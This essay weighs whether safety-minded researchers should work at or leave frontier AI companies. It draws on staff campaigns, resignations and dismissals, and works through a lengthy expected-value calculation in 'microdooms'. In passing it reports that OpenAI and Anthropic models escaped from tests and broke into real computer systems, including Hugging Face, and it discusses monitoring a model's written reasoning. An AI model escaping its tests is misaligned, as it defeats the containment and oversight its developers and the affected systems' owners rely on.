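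Hirschman also saw that nobody can fully leave an organisation that endangers the public. A researcher who quits a frontier company still lives in the world its models will affect, so she has good reason to stay and argue longer than she would at an ordinary firm. But this reason gets stronger as the company gets worse, because there is more harm to prevent. Hirschman had in mind the American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their superiors came to treat them as the official doubters, whose objections everyone expected and could discount.

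The cost of replacing staff gives a rough idea of how much they can win by threatening to leave. The German study of workers' deaths put that cost at 65 to 278 per cent of a worker's annual pay, so losing a researcher on $1 million a year would cost a company up to $2.8 million, and losing ten up to $28 million. To avoid that loss, a company might improve its whistleblowing policy or assign more staff to a safety test, but it won't agree to a long delay to a model it expects to earn billions. Star AI researchers may cost much more to replace than German workers, but winning a large concession would still take a threat from a great many people or from a few the company can't do without.

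### What an insider's influence depends on

An insider can change a decision only if three things are true:

1. The decision is still open. By the time a safety team sees a finished model, managers may already have promised it to customers.
2. She has access to the people who will make it, or to someone they trust.
3. She is willing to pay the cost of pressing the point, which could be her colleagues' goodwill, her promotion or her job.

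Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that she will have access to a decision worth 100 microdooms while it is still open. If she would press the point half the time, and doing so would change the outcome one time in twenty, her influence is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 100, or half a microdoom. If she would really press it only one time in ten, her influence is worth a tenth of a microdoom.

Her willingness is the hardest of these figures to judge, because she may never have tested it. In *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic can't see when safety staff who are waiting for the right moment will ever resist, and asks, "If not now, when?" A useful answer would name a particular decision and the date by which the company has to make it.

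### What staff have won from inside

The most powerful threat by AI staff so far had little to do with safety. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who did. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of losing so many staff defeated the board's attempt to oust Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had supported the removal, publicly expressed regret, and Altman was back within five days, according to Fortune (2025).

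All three conditions held. The board could still reverse its decision, it couldn't ignore nearly the whole workforce, and Microsoft's guarantee meant staff would lose little by leaving. But the staff overruled a board whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to its investors. A threat of mass exit can enforce whatever most employees want, but a worried minority can't use it.

A smaller campaign in 2026 is a better model for such a minority. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, and he had committed another $25 million. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which employees pressed the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to clarify OpenAI's links to the fund. On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing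 itself from the fund. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) recounts that the chief strategy officer had previewed the post to staff. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that by July seven employees had also given more than $215,000 of their own money to a rival fund that backs candidates who favour tighter safety rules.

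Brockman then told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) attributed his decision to fear that talented staff would leave for Anthropic. If so, voice worked as Hirschman described, backed by the possibility of exit. But Leading the Future kept the first $25 million, and Transformer reports that one of the group's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". The concession also cost OpenAI no money, since the donation would have come from Brockman.

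In July 2026, a far larger group of 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Of these, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff.

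The petition is weaker evidence of staff power than its many signatures suggest. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, so employees weren't confronting their managers. The signatories addressed it to the government and didn't say what they would do if the government refused. Some still thought signing was risky. akrolsmir's copy of the list, saved on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous.

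Both companies responded warmly to the petition. iFeng's *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026) quotes OpenAI as accepting that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress. Altman said much the same in an interview, although he had criticised the lack of technical detail in a 2023 letter calling for a slowdown. Anthropic pointed out that it had called for such tools the month before, so the petition can't have changed its position much.

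Nolan goes further, reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the petition. But they had another strong reason to pause, because that summer both companies disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and broken into real computer systems. PBS reports that they paused some evaluations when they made the announcements. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also links OpenAI's pause in parts of its model development to the most serious break-in, at the AI platform Hugging Face. The petition probably played only a small part. The pause was also short, because on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

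Staff have won a public statement, the end of a donation and perhaps part of a short pause. There is no well-documented case of employees stopping the release of a dangerous model. But a company has little reason to publicise such a case, and an employee who persuades her manager in private may never be able to mention it. Resignations are public, so the visible record probably makes speaking up from inside look less effective than it is.

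### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff who speak up can also lose their jobs. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI didn't say what the information was or who received it.

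The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability, which is the ability to catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes.

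All three deny leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers' account is more specific, so OpenAI could more easily disprove it, but the researchers have reputations to protect and the company may have legal reasons for saying little. The effect on other staff doesn't depend much on who is right. Korbak and colleagues write that the rules for working with outsiders during the investigation were still being developed, and that conduct that seemed normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. If remaining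 staff believe this, they will be less willing to raise concerns with an outside evaluator. In the earlier calculation, halving that willingness halves the value of an insider's influence.

The most concrete fear expressed in the letter was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR. Instead, the company named METR as one of its four embedded assessors in November, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

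### What the departures achieved

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led the superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Leike explained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). According to Lawfare, OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as they left.

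This is the clearest case of a company changing its conduct after staff left, and the change was for the worse. OpenAI closed the team, though it might have done so anyway, since the team was already losing its fight for resources. The public did learn from the departures that OpenAI had mostly not kept its promise of computing power for the team. The departures also drew attention to OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, which the company then dropped.

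Mrinank Sharma (2026), in *Why I Left Anthropic*, gave much less specific reasons. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on ways to make the company more open internally. He warned that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, and described how hard he found it to let values govern actions, in himself, the company and society. He planned to write and perhaps study poetry. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) applied his remark about pressure specifically to the safety team, which made it sound more like an accusation than it was.

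Sharma hadn't expected so much attention. His departure was one of at least four prominent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). But confidentiality agreements kept him from sharing the internal documents in which he had set out his concerns, so outsiders had nothing to check or act on. Later that month Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The company had presumably been preparing that change for some time, so his leaving probably neither caused nor hindered it.

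Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had a much larger effect on public attention. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he had worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a more capable model, so his resignation also took some labor away from capabilities work. He said he was leaving because the companies were racing towards self-improving AI and gambling with people's lives, and giving up his equity made him easier to believe. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders took up the warning within days. Coxon's resignation also led Joe Benton, who had already left Anthropic, to publish his own reasons earlier than planned.

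It is harder to say what Coxon changed in policy or company conduct, because so much was already happening.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins by their models and pause some evaluations | PBS |
| Late July | More than 1,100 employees call for tools to pace AI development | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Late August | METR publishes its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | ABC News |
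| Early September | Coxon resigns | Nolan |
| 12 September | Altman promises independent evaluators employee-like access | Korbak and colleagues |

Of the changes in company conduct, the promise of access is the most likely to have been an effect of his post, since Anthropic and then OpenAI made it within a week. The publicity may well have hurried them. But METR had already spent the summer investigating OpenAI's models, and companies rarely arrange something so delicate in five days, so the idea was probably under discussion before he resigned.

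The link between the resignation and government policy is weaker. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported a new dialogue on AI between the US and China in late September, and an accord between six AI companies and the White House in October. The break-ins could explain both the dialogue and the accord without Coxon. They were also the reason the UN Security Council called Bengio to speak. In the week of the resignation, the US Treasury Secretary was still ruling out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

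Benton's departure should be judged mostly by what he does next. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. He thinks companies could restrain themselves together if they had political support and protection from antitrust law, but doubts the political support will come while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing. He wants to show that independent checks are possible. METR got its employee-like access to Anthropic in October and would very likely have got it without him, so his contribution depends on how much he improves its assessments. His move also shows that people can leave a company and still influence it, because a company that has let evaluators in has to deal with what they find.

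David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in early October after three and a half years. He argued in an essay in The Atlantic that AI companies need the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He again described a broken culture in an NPR interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

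OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, and no change in its conduct can be traced to him. His criticism may matter more over time than Coxon's, because it concerns a procedure he knew well. A regulator could require a company to show that a model is safe before release, and cite him on why fixing it afterwards isn't enough.

### Bengio's appeal and the case for staying

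On 8 October, five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety work inside them isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with getting the next model ready to ship. He rejected the claim that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that only it would use such AI morally. He didn't expect adequate regulation in time. He offered his nonprofit, LawZero, as an alternative, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

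Bengio also quoted Coxon's explanation of why colleagues stay, which is an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. This resembles the trap Hirschman described, because someone who has accepted the race will find no development bad enough to make her leave.

Bengio's appeal is strongest for people who do capabilities work. They add to the speed-up every week, and few of them have any say over how the company uses the result. It is weaker for safety researchers, because even if Bengio is right that the companies' safety work as a whole isn't slowing the race enough, one person's work could still lower the risk. LawZero, his alternative, also can't hire everyone, and a specialist in monitoring a company's unreleased models may have nowhere else to do that work.

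Staff who leave and staff who stay can make each other more effective. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed his warnings while still leading teams at Anthropic, and Hubinger added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled or out of date, but it can't easily say that about its own head of alignment science. Their support was probably one reason Coxon's resignation had more effect than earlier ones, and nobody inside could have backed him up if every worried researcher had already left.

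Korbak and colleagues, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, made a similar case in the week of Bengio's appeal. They call researchers inside the company a "frontline defense", because insiders see risks before anyone else. They urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission, and didn't tell them to resign. Having just lost their jobs, they had less reason than most to flatter the company. But people who believed in an employer for years may find it hard to conclude that they should have left.

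These replies justify staying only for people who use their position to influence the company. Hubinger and Marks spoke publicly about their employer, under their own names. A researcher who agrees with them in private but never raises the matter with anyone who could act on it contributes only her ordinary work, and should leave influence out of her estimate.

An employee can resign with a public explanation only once, and if she stays now she can still do so next year. That favours waiting if she expects an important decision soon. But if she waits until she has lost access to inside information, she will have less to tell the public, and if the company has trained a dangerous model by then, her warning may come too late to help.

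### Who stays behind, and who gathers in one place

Many people stay because they fear that less cautious colleagues would take over. Suppose 30 people on a team of 100 would refuse to work on a release they thought dangerous. If 15 of them resign, and only one in ten of their replacements would refuse, the team is left with 16 or 17 people who would refuse. A manager could then carry on much more easily without the people who refuse.

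One departure can lead to others, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on long-term AI safety had left within several months, and told Fortune (2024) that those focused on safety were being "increasingly marginalized". Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher, then resigned, citing how the culture had changed since important colleagues left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*.

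But OpenAI still had worried employees two years later, when 394 of them signed the petition and others pushed its president into giving up a donation. It had kept hiring, and some of the newcomers cared a great deal about safety, including Balesni, who came from Apollo Research, and Korbak, who came from Anthropic. The fear that quitting will leave a company to reckless people is reasonable over months, when a particular release may be at stake, but there is less reason for it over years.

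Where people go after leaving also matters. Leike moved to Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI. If most safety researchers end up at Anthropic, other companies have fewer people to object to a dangerous model, and a catastrophe at any one of them could affect everyone. Researchers who work together may also develop the same blind spots, and nonprofits lose people who could have checked Anthropic's work from outside.

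A newcomer usually adds less to a large team than to a small one. If each doubling of a safety team adds the same amount of value, one more person on a team of 50 adds about four times as much as one more on a team of 200. Even if the company with the smaller team acts on its researchers' findings half as often as the other company, the newcomer still does about twice as much good there. Anthropic, as the company with the larger team, becomes the better choice only if it acts on findings more than four times as often, or if the work needs a large group of specialists in one place.

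Concentration also affects staff's bargaining power. OpenAI's staff can credibly threaten to join a rival with a better reputation for safety, which may have helped change Brockman's mind. Anthropic's staff can't make that threat if they believe, as many do, that no other company would act as responsibly. They can still leave for METR, LawZero or a government institute, so well-funded jobs outside the industry may give staff more bargaining power even if they never take those jobs.

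## Combining the estimates in one calculation

The invented example below adds up all these effects. A safety researcher has offers from a frontier AI company and a small nonprofit, and expects to stay three years at whichever she chooses. Every input is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and readers can replace any of them.

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| How far the company brings powerful AI forward | 60 days |
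| Company staff, who share that speed-up equally | 5,000 |
| Value of one day's delay | 0.01 percentage points of catastrophic risk |
| Safety researchers in the world | 1,500 |
| Risk they remove between them | 2 percentage points |
| What one more researcher adds | A third of the average |
| Next candidate's direct effect in the company job | 80 per cent of hers |
| Chance that the next candidate fills the post if she declines (p) | 0.9 |
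| Next candidate's effect if she accepts (A_next) | 1 microdoom |
| Her effect at the nonprofit (A_you) | 2 microdooms, in a post that would otherwise stay empty |

### The total for one job

One percentage point is 10,000 microdooms, so each day of delay reduces risk by 100 microdooms. The company brings powerful AI forward by 60 days, which adds 6,000 microdooms. Her share is 6,000 / 5,000, or 1.2 microdooms, and she brings powerful AI forward by about 17 minutes.

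The 1,500 safety researchers remove 20,000 microdooms between them, an average of 13.3 each. A third of that is 4.4, so her direct effect is 4.4 − 1.2, or +3.2 microdooms.

The next candidate would have a direct effect of 80 per cent of 3.2, or 2.6. The replacement formula then gives:

Impact = (3.2 − A_you) − 0.9 × (2.6 − 1) = 1.8 − A_you

If she would otherwise do nothing relevant to AI, A_you is zero and her impact is +1.8. Compared with the nonprofit job, it is −0.2.

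So the company job is net positive but still the worse choice, because most of her work there would get done without her, while her work at the nonprofit would not.

Including replaceability reverses the choice here, because the company job scores higher on direct effects alone, 3.2 to 2. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. Her estimate of p may be poor, but leaving replacement out means setting p to zero, which is almost certainly a worse estimate.

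The result also depends on the assumption that one more researcher adds a third of the average researcher's benefit. Taylor (2022), in *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, first divided the field's whole benefit by the number of researchers, until a commenter pointed out that a newcomer adds less than the average. A third is the right fraction if the benefit grows with the cube root of the number of researchers, in which case doubling the field would raise its benefit from 2 points to about 2.5. If the benefit grows with the logarithm instead, one more researcher adds about a seventh of the average, and her direct effect falls to +0.6.

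### Which input decides the answer

The direct effect reaches zero if a day's delay is worth 0.037 percentage points, about 3.7 times the assumed figure. Her impact compared with doing nothing relevant reaches zero only at about 6.4 times the assumed figure, because someone else would probably have caused most of the same speed-up and the next candidate does useful work elsewhere.

To find the input that matters most, she can vary the inputs one at a time, each across the range she finds believable, and see how much the total changes. These ranges are also assumptions.

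| Input | Range tried | Impact compared with nothing relevant | Impact compared with the nonprofit job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her effect at the nonprofit | 0.5 to 4 microdooms | +1.8 throughout | +1.3 to −2.2 |
| Next candidate's effect elsewhere | 0 to 2 microdooms | +0.9 to +2.7 | −1.1 to +0.7 |
| Next candidate's direct effect in the job | 50 to 100 per cent of hers | +2.7 to +1.2 | +0.7 to −0.8 |
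| Value of a day's delay | 0.002 to 0.04 points | +2.1 to +0.8 | +0.1 to −1.2 |
| Chance the next candidate fills the post | 0.5 to 1 | +2.4 to +1.6 | +0.4 to −0.4 |
| Risk that all safety researchers remove | 0.5 to 8 points | +0.2 to +8.2 | −0.3 to +0.2 |

How much the whole field reduces risk greatly affects whether she should work on AI safety at all, but has little effect on which of the two jobs she should take. If safety research works four times as well as she assumed, her work at the nonprofit is four times as valuable too, and so is whatever the next candidate does elsewhere. The last row of the table therefore changes all three together. If she had raised only the value of the company job, its advantage over the nonprofit would have appeared to be 3.5 microdooms instead of 0.2.

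Her choice between the jobs depends mostly on how much good she would do at the nonprofit. Fortunately, she can learn more about that in a week of asking questions, whereas she can't find out what a day's delay is worth by asking. Carlsmith seems to have reached a similar view without doing a calculation. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that much of his uncertainty about the move concerned whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere.

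Changing one input at a time can make a result look more robust than it is. Every figure in the table's third column is positive, but if the field removes only half a point of risk and a day's delay is worth 0.04 points, her impact compared with doing nothing relevant is −0.8.

### Using ranges

A better method is to vary all the inputs at once. For each input, she writes down a low value and a high value, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. A spreadsheet then draws a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this several thousand times. If an input affects both jobs, as the value of safety research in general does, the spreadsheet should use the same draw for both.

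Suppose she thinks the risk she removes through safety work and the risk she adds by speeding up AI could each be ten times smaller or larger than her best guess. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her direct effect is negative in about 25 per cent of random draws. If she narrows both ranges to a factor of three, the share falls to about 8 per cent.

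The average of the draws is easier to misread. With the tenfold ranges, the average direct effect is 8.6 microdooms, compared with 3.2 from the best guesses, because a few draws with very large safety gains pull the average up. The job now looks almost three times as good, although she has only admitted to knowing less and has learned nothing in its favour. She should write down the chance of doing harm next to the average, and check how much of the average comes from the most extreme draws.

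### When the sign is unknown

Some people can't tell whether their job lowers or raises risk, most likely because they are unsure of the value of a day's delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observes that researchers have put a lot of effort into estimating when powerful AI will arrive, but apparently much less into estimating how its arrival date affects the risk.

The assumed 0.01 points a day is 3.65 points a year, and the direct effect changes sign at about 13.5 points a year. If someone puts catastrophic risk at 5 per cent, a year's delay can't remove 13.5 points, so an average share of the speed-up probably won't outweigh a safety gain of the assumed size. Someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent and thinks another year of preparation would halve it is very close to the threshold, and should say that the sign is unknown.

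A day may also be worth more at one time than at another. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people already alive, and finds that it is often best to move quickly to AI about as capable as people and then pause briefly. If that is right, losing a day now may do little harm, while losing one during the pause could do a great deal. The hardware overhang could even make an early delay harmful. Anyone who holds these views needs separate values for early and late speed-up.

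Putting a small probability of harm into a spreadsheet doesn't necessarily deal with the problem. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a student's post, left the chance that safety research does harm out of its model. When a commenter pointed this out, the student suggested a 90 per cent chance that each doubling of staff cuts risk by a tenth and a 10 per cent chance that it raises risk by a tenth. That lowers the expected benefit by only a fifth, so the answer hardly changes. The commenter preferred to test a job by explaining why safety work has done harm in the past and how you will avoid repeating it. This is more useful for someone choosing a job. If the researcher can say which of her projects would help the company sell its models, she can estimate the speed-up from those projects, and perhaps turn them down.

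### Estimates that people have published

Published estimates of how much a career in AI safety changes catastrophic risk differ by a factor of more than a thousand. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, whose author calls its models extremely naive, estimates that one additional career averts 49 microdooms. The first model assumes that about 350 people work in the field, that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would remove 20 percentage points of risk, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. If 1,500 people already work in the field, the estimate falls to about 12 microdooms. A second model assumes that growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people would remove 10 percentage points of risk, with each added person removing the same amount, and gives 10 microdooms per career.

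The post concludes that one more professional averts at least one microdoom under every model. But none of the models includes a speed-up, so none could have produced a negative number. They also leave out the replacement effect. Because they estimate only the safety gain, their results should be compared with the 4.4 in the worked case, not with the final +1.8 or −0.2.

The student's calculator, published in 2026, uses much more pessimistic assumptions: each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5 per cent of its current level, a new graduate will have less than four working years before powerful AI arrives, and 70 per cent of the graduate's contribution would have happened anyway. With a 0.75 per cent probability of catastrophe, these inputs give a few hundredths of a microdoom. The student had attributed the 0.75 per cent to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, until one of its members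 pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25 per cent. Using that figure makes the result about 33 times larger, or about one microdoom. Mistakes like this are hard to notice from the total because nobody knows what the total should be. The student couldn't remember where the wrong number had come from, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

Other people have argued about the speed-up without giving a full total. The adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours treated the harm from one more researcher as small because that person would add only a six-thousandth to the authors at a large conference. But a six-thousandth of the field's progress over three years is more than four hours' worth. If each day of speed-up adds 100 microdooms, those hours add about 18, four times the safety gain in the worked case.

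The true figure is probably much lower than 18, because the conference figure is from 2021 and the field has grown, a lot of progress comes from more chips, and new researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Even so, the fraction alone can't show that the harm is negligible. The adviser's argument depends mostly on the further belief that bringing powerful AI forward reduces safety only slightly at present. 80,000 Hours is wary of such reasoning because people could use it to justify unethical actions, but it won't say the reasoning is never right.

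In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, Christiano said that he would be a small part of the effort to push AI forward even if he worked on it full-time, whereas he was a much larger part of the safety work. The researcher in the worked case also makes up a larger share of safety research, as one of 1,500 researchers, than of her company, as one of 5,000 staff. Her net effect also depends on the totals, which the case sets at 2 points of benefit from all safety research and 0.6 points of harm from the company's speed-up. If the total harm were several times the total benefit, she would add more risk than she removed, despite her smaller share of the harm.

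Someone replied to Christiano that people who are right about AI risk may also be right about other things that most AI researchers get wrong, and so contribute far more to progress than their numbers suggest. In the worked case, a researcher who speeds up AI four times as much as the average employee has a negative direct effect. RLHF suggests that this can happen. Christiano also thought that, for people seriously trying to do good, work that achieves nothing is usually a bigger concern than work that does harm. But at a frontier company, a researcher whose safety work achieves nothing still does harm by speeding up AI. In the worked case, her direct effect is then −1.2.

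In another online exchange, two people argued over how small a loss elsewhere would cancel the good done at a company. One supposed that frontier companies have a 20 per cent chance of making superintelligence safe, and said raising this to 20.01 per cent would be an incredible achievement for one person. The other supposed that nonprofits would solve the problem with 80 per cent probability given enough time. In that case, the employee does net harm if speeding up the company lowers the nonprofits' chance by just 0.0025 points.

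That threshold is correct if the two efforts are independent and either one would be enough. Raising the company's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points then reduces the overall risk by 0.002 points, or 20 microdooms, because the company's success matters only in the 20 per cent of cases where the nonprofits fail. Lowering the nonprofits' chance of success by 0.0025 points adds the same 20 microdooms, because their success matters in the 80 per cent of cases where the company fails. If a day's delay reduces risk by 100 microdooms, the employee would have to bring AI forward by almost five hours to cancel the benefit, which is about 17 times the average employee's share in the worked case. So the threshold is less alarming than it looks, though a reduction of 20 microdooms is also very large for one person.

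But the two efforts may both have to succeed, with nonprofits finding the method and the company then using it properly. With the same two probabilities, the nonprofits' chance would then have to fall by 0.04 points to cancel the employee's contribution, sixteen times as much as before. The two people could have agreed on every number and still disagreed about the job, because they hadn't settled whether either the company or the nonprofits could succeed alone.

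A capabilities researcher at Anthropic believed that the work reduces existential risk overall, but put the chance that it is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at around 25 per cent. At those odds, the expected result is good only if the harm from a mistake would be less than three times as large as the benefit otherwise. "Immensely harmful" sounds as though it could be more than that, so the estimate also needs a number for how bad the mistake would be.

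The safety researcher with tenfold ranges also had a 25 per cent chance of a negative direct effect, but this is a coincidence. Much of her uncertainty is about her own project, and a colleague's project may succeed even if hers fails. A capabilities researcher relies on the judgement that making Anthropic's models stronger lowers the risk. If that judgement is wrong, everyone at the company who relied on it does harm at the same time.

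### Donated pay as a separate line

Someone at a frontier company may earn enough for their donations to do more good than their work. To compare the two, suppose that a nonprofit can hire one more safety researcher for $200,000 a year, including overheads, who would avert the same 4.4 microdooms over three years. Averting a microdoom then costs about $135,000. If the company job lets our researcher give $50,000 a year more than she could at the nonprofit, the extra $150,000 over three years averts about 1.1 microdooms. Added to the −0.2, this makes the company job better by 0.9 microdooms.

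She should count only what she would donate beyond what she could give from a nonprofit salary, and only if a charity can use it. If the charity would have found another donor for half of its new posts, she should count half of the 1.1. A charity that has the money but can't find anyone good enough to hire would gain more from hiring her than from her donation.

How much risk her donation averts depends on the cost of averting a microdoom, which nobody knows, and the $135,000 is only a guess. That cost is easy to confuse with the value of averting one. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* puts the value at $40 million, by multiplying 8,000 lives by the roughly $5,000 that the best global health charities need to save a life. This is what averting a microdoom would be worth to someone who otherwise gives to those charities. Dividing her donation by $40 million gives less than a two-hundredth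 of a microdoom, but that doesn't estimate how much risk the donation averts.

She should keep this line separate from the value of the work, because she may never make the donations, and a large planned donation can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If she expects to give away $1 million of shares, for example, the line comes to 7.4 microdooms, enough to justify almost any job in the worked case. The shares are also likely to be worth most if the company grows quickly, which may be when its speed-up is greatest. Owning them also gives her a reason to judge the company kindly. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting equity that could lose a great deal of value if he concluded that further training was unsafe. With a separate line, she can see whether the job is favourable only when the donations are included.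 If it is, she should ask how sure she is that she will make them.

### Whether to act on the total

Someone choosing between two job offers relies on guesses about speed-up and replacement even if she never does a calculation. Writing the guesses down lets other people find mistakes, as the commenters did for Taylor and the student. It can also show that a conclusion holds even when people disagree a lot about the inputs. Taylor varied his inputs and found that only an unusual combination of confident beliefs would stop a career in AI safety from looking extremely valuable, so he decided that he needn't reconsider the choice more than once every few years. But he was comparing safety work with something like an ordinary academic career. His method is much less reassuring for choosing between two safety jobs, where small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer.

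The case against acting on the total is that most of the inputs have never been tested. A commenter on the microdooms post cites an argument that Holden Karnofsky made in 2011, when he ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, against taking estimates of expected value literally even when they are unbiased. The commenter adds that the impact of health charities is already hard to estimate, even though they get much quicker feedback than AI safety researchers do. When someone compares many jobs, the one with the highest total is also likely to be one whose errors happened to raise the estimate, so its true value is probably lower.

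On this view, the numbers still help people find where they disagree. The microdooms post argues that two people with very different ideas of how many future lives are at stake can still compare jobs in microdooms. That works for many disagreements, but not for those about how long the dangerous period will last, because someone who expects it to end soon may think that a given piece of work removes much more of the total risk.

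The student would act on a comparison between careers only if one came out at least five times better, and describes this threshold as a hunch. It is a sensible rule for comparing AI safety with preventing pandemics, where almost every input differs. A smaller gap may be enough for two jobs in AI safety, because many of the errors affect both equally. But 1.8 and 2 are far too close under any sensible rule. The researcher in the worked case should treat the two jobs as equal for now, and find out what the nonprofit would have her do and where the company's other candidate is likely to go. If the jobs still look equal, she could reasonably choose the one that would teach her more. Carlsmith gave a similar reason for moving to Anthropic, writing that it was plausible enough as the best place for him "to be worth getting more direct data on".

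## Whether a favourable total makes the job permissible

A job can lower catastrophic risk overall and still be wrong to take, because it may require you to do serious harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams gives a well-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on the research either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the next candidate would pursue the work with more zeal.

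George's total is favourable, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much happiness they produce overall, would tell him to accept. Williams thinks that answer is wrong. He holds that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, whereas a utilitarian makes George just as responsible for whatever the zealous man does if George refuses. He objects that George has built his life partly around certain commitments, and the utilitarian expects him to drop one whenever other people's plans mean that dropping it would produce more happiness overall. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, because his actions would no longer come from his own convictions. This objection doesn't depend on George feeling bad, since a utilitarian can count bad feelings, and one man's feelings rarely change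 the total much.

Integrity doesn't always outweigh a better outcome. In a companion example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams supposes that Jim should probably do it, though he denies that this is obvious. Someone who expects to avert a microdoom, or 8,000 lives in expectation, may feel closer to Jim than to George. But Jim can see the people he would save and knows what will happen if he refuses, while someone considering an AI job has to guess whom they would save and what would happen if they turned it down.

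Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, reply that George is putting his own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. Williams answers that this treats George's revulsion as just an unpleasant feeling, when for George it expresses a judgement that the work is wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Glover sees some sense in this, but adds that people can overrule a moral feeling without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by experiments on animals might think about the medical benefits and decide that their first reaction was excessive.

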